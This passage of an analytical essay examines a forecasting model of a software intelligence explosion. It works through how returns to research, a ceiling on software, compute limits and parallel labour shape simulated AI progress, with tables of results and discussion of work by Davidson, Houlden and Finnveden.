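The ceiling looks unimportant in the table because r is only 1.2 in those rows. A formula for the peak pace shows why this matters. Each doubling of software doubles the pace p × (1 − 1/r) times, and r falls in a straight line towards zero at the ceiling. Adding up these contributions until r reaches 1 gives approximately

log₂(peak pace / starting pace) = p × D × (1 − 1/r − ln(r)/r)

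where D is the number of doublings to the ceiling, r is its starting value (above 1) and ln is the natural logarithm. The bracket is about 0.015 if r starts at 1.2 and 0.22 if it starts at 2.4, so doubling r makes the bracket 15 times larger. D multiplies the bracket, and when the bracket is close to zero, even a much larger D adds little.

If D is 88, Forethought's median, and p is 0.3, the formula gives a peak pace 1.3 times the starting pace when r is 1.2 and 55 times the starting pace when r is 2.4.

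The next table shows AI progress in the first year at the median speed-up of 8, with the peak pace relative to the starting pace in brackets.

| Starting r | Ceiling 6 years away | Ceiling 11 years away | Ceiling 16 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 years (1 times) | 1.5 years (1 times) | 1.5 years (1 times) |
| 1.2 | 3.4 years (1.2 times) | 4.4 years (1.3 times) | 5.2 years (1.5 times) |
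| 2.4 | 5.8 years (9 times) | 10.3 years (55 times) | 14.7 years (340 times) |

At r = 0.6, progress slows from the first day and never gets near any of the ceilings. At r = 2.4, software covers over nine tenths of the distance to the ceiling within a year, wherever the ceiling is, so the ceiling almost entirely determines the size of the explosion. The argument about how efficiently a machine could learn therefore matters little to someone confident that r is about 1, but it is most of what remains to settle for someone who thinks r is well above 2.

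The chance of a very fast explosion also depends on both r and the ceiling. Finnveden's simulation gave an 18% chance of ten years of progress in one year, and he changed its settings one at a time to see what kept that chance low. Removing the ceiling raised it to about 60%, roughly the probability that r starts above 1. Setting r to 3.6 and keeping the ceiling also raised it to about 60%, roughly the probability that the ceiling is more than ten years away. A very fast explosion needs both conditions, and multiplying their probabilities gives a little over a third. Changing the initial speed-up moved the result by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

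In the online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, Davidson widened the range for the ceiling. This raised the chance of more than 15 years of progress in four months from close to zero to about 10%, but barely changed the chance of three years of progress in one year.

The highest peak in this table is no more believable than the 7,000, since it would require software to double every 48 minutes. If software could never double in less than a day, the peak in that run would fall from 340 times the starting pace to 11 times, but the first year would still bring 14.7 years of AI progress, because a hundred doublings at one a day take little more than three months. With a minimum of a week, the first year would bring about six years of progress. A forecast can therefore greatly overstate the peak pace and still be nearly right about the first year's total progress, provided that the minimum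 doubling time is days rather than weeks.

### Changing the equations

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that claims about the feedback loop rest on misspecified models as well as weak data. The next table shows the effect of changing one structural assumption at a time while keeping the median inputs fixed.

| Change to the median run | AI progress in the first year | Peak pace, compared with before full automation |
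|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 years | 11 times |
| r stays at 1.2 until the ceiling | 11 | 160 |
| r falls three times as steeply | 2.6 | 9 |
| Elasticity of 0.7, with a fixed number of experiments | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Twice the effect from compute, from the first day | 5.9 | 21 |

**How returns decline.** If r stays at 1.2 until software reaches the ceiling, the median run covers all 11 years of AI progress in ten and a half months. If r falls three times as steeply as Forethought assumes, the first year brings less than three years of progress. The two cases have the same starting r and the same ceiling, but they differ fourfold, much more than when the ceiling moves from one end of its range to the other. The shape of the decline changes the size, the duration and the peak pace.

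The assumed steady decline in r also affects the two headline probabilities differently. Finnveden found that keeping r constant until the ceiling raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 18% to 33%. He estimated that the decline lowers the chance of three years of progress by only 5 to 10 percentage points, because r hasn't fallen far by then.

There is almost no evidence about the shape of r's decline, because past growth rates can't show how r will behave after many more orders of magnitude of growth. One commenter on the paper gave a reason to expect a steeper decline, which is that insights about training go out of date as systems grow. A method that works today may fail in a system ten or a hundred times larger. The growth law leaves out this effect. If researchers had to keep replacing old insights, part of their effort would only maintain past progress, and r would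 effectively be lower.

**Scarce compute.** An elasticity below 1 caps the pace of the explosion and so also limits its size, most of all in the runs that would otherwise be the most explosive. With r at 3.6 and an elasticity of 1, software gains 11 years of AI progress in about three months. With the same r, an elasticity of 0.7 and a fixed number of experiments, it gains about two years of progress in nearly three years. Software then doesn't get close to its ceiling, so the distance to the ceiling no longer matters.

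If better software means experiments need less compute, as Davidson argues, the median run has 1.5 years of AI progress in its first year instead of 0.7. Whether this holds for the experiments that matter is therefore about as important as the value of the elasticity.

**Limits on parallel work.** Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once mostly affects how long the explosion lasts. If the limit held software progress at a steady eight times its old pace, software would add four years of AI progress each year. It could then reach a ceiling 11 years of progress away in under three years, if researchers could keep up that pace. Without the limit, and with r at 2.4, software would cover most of that distance in the first year. The total gain is similar with the limit, but people would have much longer to react.

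The limit reduces the size of the explosion only if it rises too slowly to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. At r = 2.4, a 16% rise with each doubling of software is enough, compared with 33% at the median r, so a high r also makes the forecast less sensitive to this assumption.

**Growing compute.** More chips mostly make an explosion faster. At the recent rate of growth, chips contribute half a year of AI progress each year, so Davidson's more conservative estimate is that including them would raise the progress made in one year from four years' worth to four and a half. But extra chips also speed up software research. He calculates that if r is 0.5, each doubling of compute eventually leads to a doubling of software too, so chips would add a full year of progress instead of half a year.

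Another commenter thought even this was too low, since progress after full automation should be roughly proportional to compute. Davidson agreed about the pace, saying that a company with twice the chips might make ten years of progress in six months instead of twelve. But it might still make only about 11 years of progress in the full twelve months. He suggested modelling a doubling of compute by doubling the initial speed-up, which gives the 5.9 years in the last row of the table. The effect on the first year is larger in that row than in Davidson's example because the median run is still far from its ceiling after twelve months.

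Davidson and Houlden's gradual-boost variant assumes that the stock of compute grows 4,096-fold over the five years before full automation and then stops growing. Davidson thinks this is probably the best version of the model, because a user can account for chips that arrive after full automation by choosing a higher final speed-up. But he thinks it needs more testing.

**A new kind of AI.** Replying to a reader of his paper with Houlden, Davidson described how a new paradigm could change the usual link between effective compute and ability. Each doubling of compute might add as much ability as a thousandfold increase does today. A tenfold gain in efficiency would then equal ten orders of magnitude by the old measure, or ten years of AI progress. Forecasters who counted efficiency within the new paradigm would record a fizzle, even though the systems' abilities had grown enormously. No choice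 of r or ceiling within Forethought's ranges represents this case, and nobody has a good way to estimate its probability.

### Do the random draws make extreme outcomes too likely or too rare?

The simulation draws r and p independently, so their values determine β, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. β ranges from 0.04 to 1.5. Before counting the effect of the extra labour, a doubling of software makes further progress 3% slower at the low end of that range and 65% slower at the high end.

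Davidson and Houlden consider drawing p and β and calculating r from them, but they defend drawing r directly because the historical evidence is about r and the alternative could easily do worse. If β ranged from a third of its median to three times its median, and p kept its present range, r would vary from 0.2 to 7.2. That range extends well beyond published estimates and would make both immediate fizzles and violent explosions more common for no good reason.

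The defence works better for the crowding parameter than for labour's share of research, which are multiplied together to give p. If crowding is less of a problem than Forethought thinks, β must be higher to explain the same history, so r doesn't change. But labour's share also determines how much of past progress came from growing compute, and Forethought has to remove that part to estimate r for a fixed stock of chips. A larger share for labour therefore raises both p and r.

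| Labour's share of research | p | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 (Forethought) | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 1.4 |

These values of r follow from Forethought's deduction for fixed compute, which implies that the relevant compute grew a third as fast as labour. The simulation draws r and p independently and ignores the connection between them, so it has too few runs in which returns are high and progress accelerates abruptly, and too few in which returns are low and progress fades gradually.

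This matters mainly for the shortest periods. With r at 3.6 and the other inputs at their medians, ten years of AI progress takes about six months if p is 0.15, three months if it is 0.3 and six weeks if it is 0.6. All three runs pass the one-year test, but the first fails the four-month test. Davidson and Houlden accept that a more sophisticated procedure is possible but doubt it would change their main conclusions much, since they are far less sure of the right input values. They are probably right about the one-year results.

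The choice of log-uniform ranges has a larger effect. If the simulation drew r uniformly between 0.4 and 3.6, the median r would be 2.0 instead of 1.2, and the probability that progress accelerates at first would rise from 58% to 81%. Drawing the initial speed-up uniformly would raise its median from 8 to 17. A log-uniform range makes more sense for quantities that forecasters know only to within some factor, because it makes an estimate equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low. Still, quoting only a range's endpoints leaves out much of what produced the forecast.

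The ranges also have fixed limits, so the simulation gives no probability to an r of 4 or a ceiling 17 years away. The limits make little difference for r. A bell-shaped distribution on the logarithmic scale, with the same median and 90% of its probability inside Forethought's range, would put about 15% on r above 2.4, compared with 18% in the simulation. It would add a 5% chance of an r above 3.6, but runs near that value already make almost all the available progress within months.

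The upper limit of Forethought's range for the ceiling matters much more, as Davidson's test with a wider range showed. The probability of the very largest explosions therefore depends mostly on where Forethought chose to set that limit.
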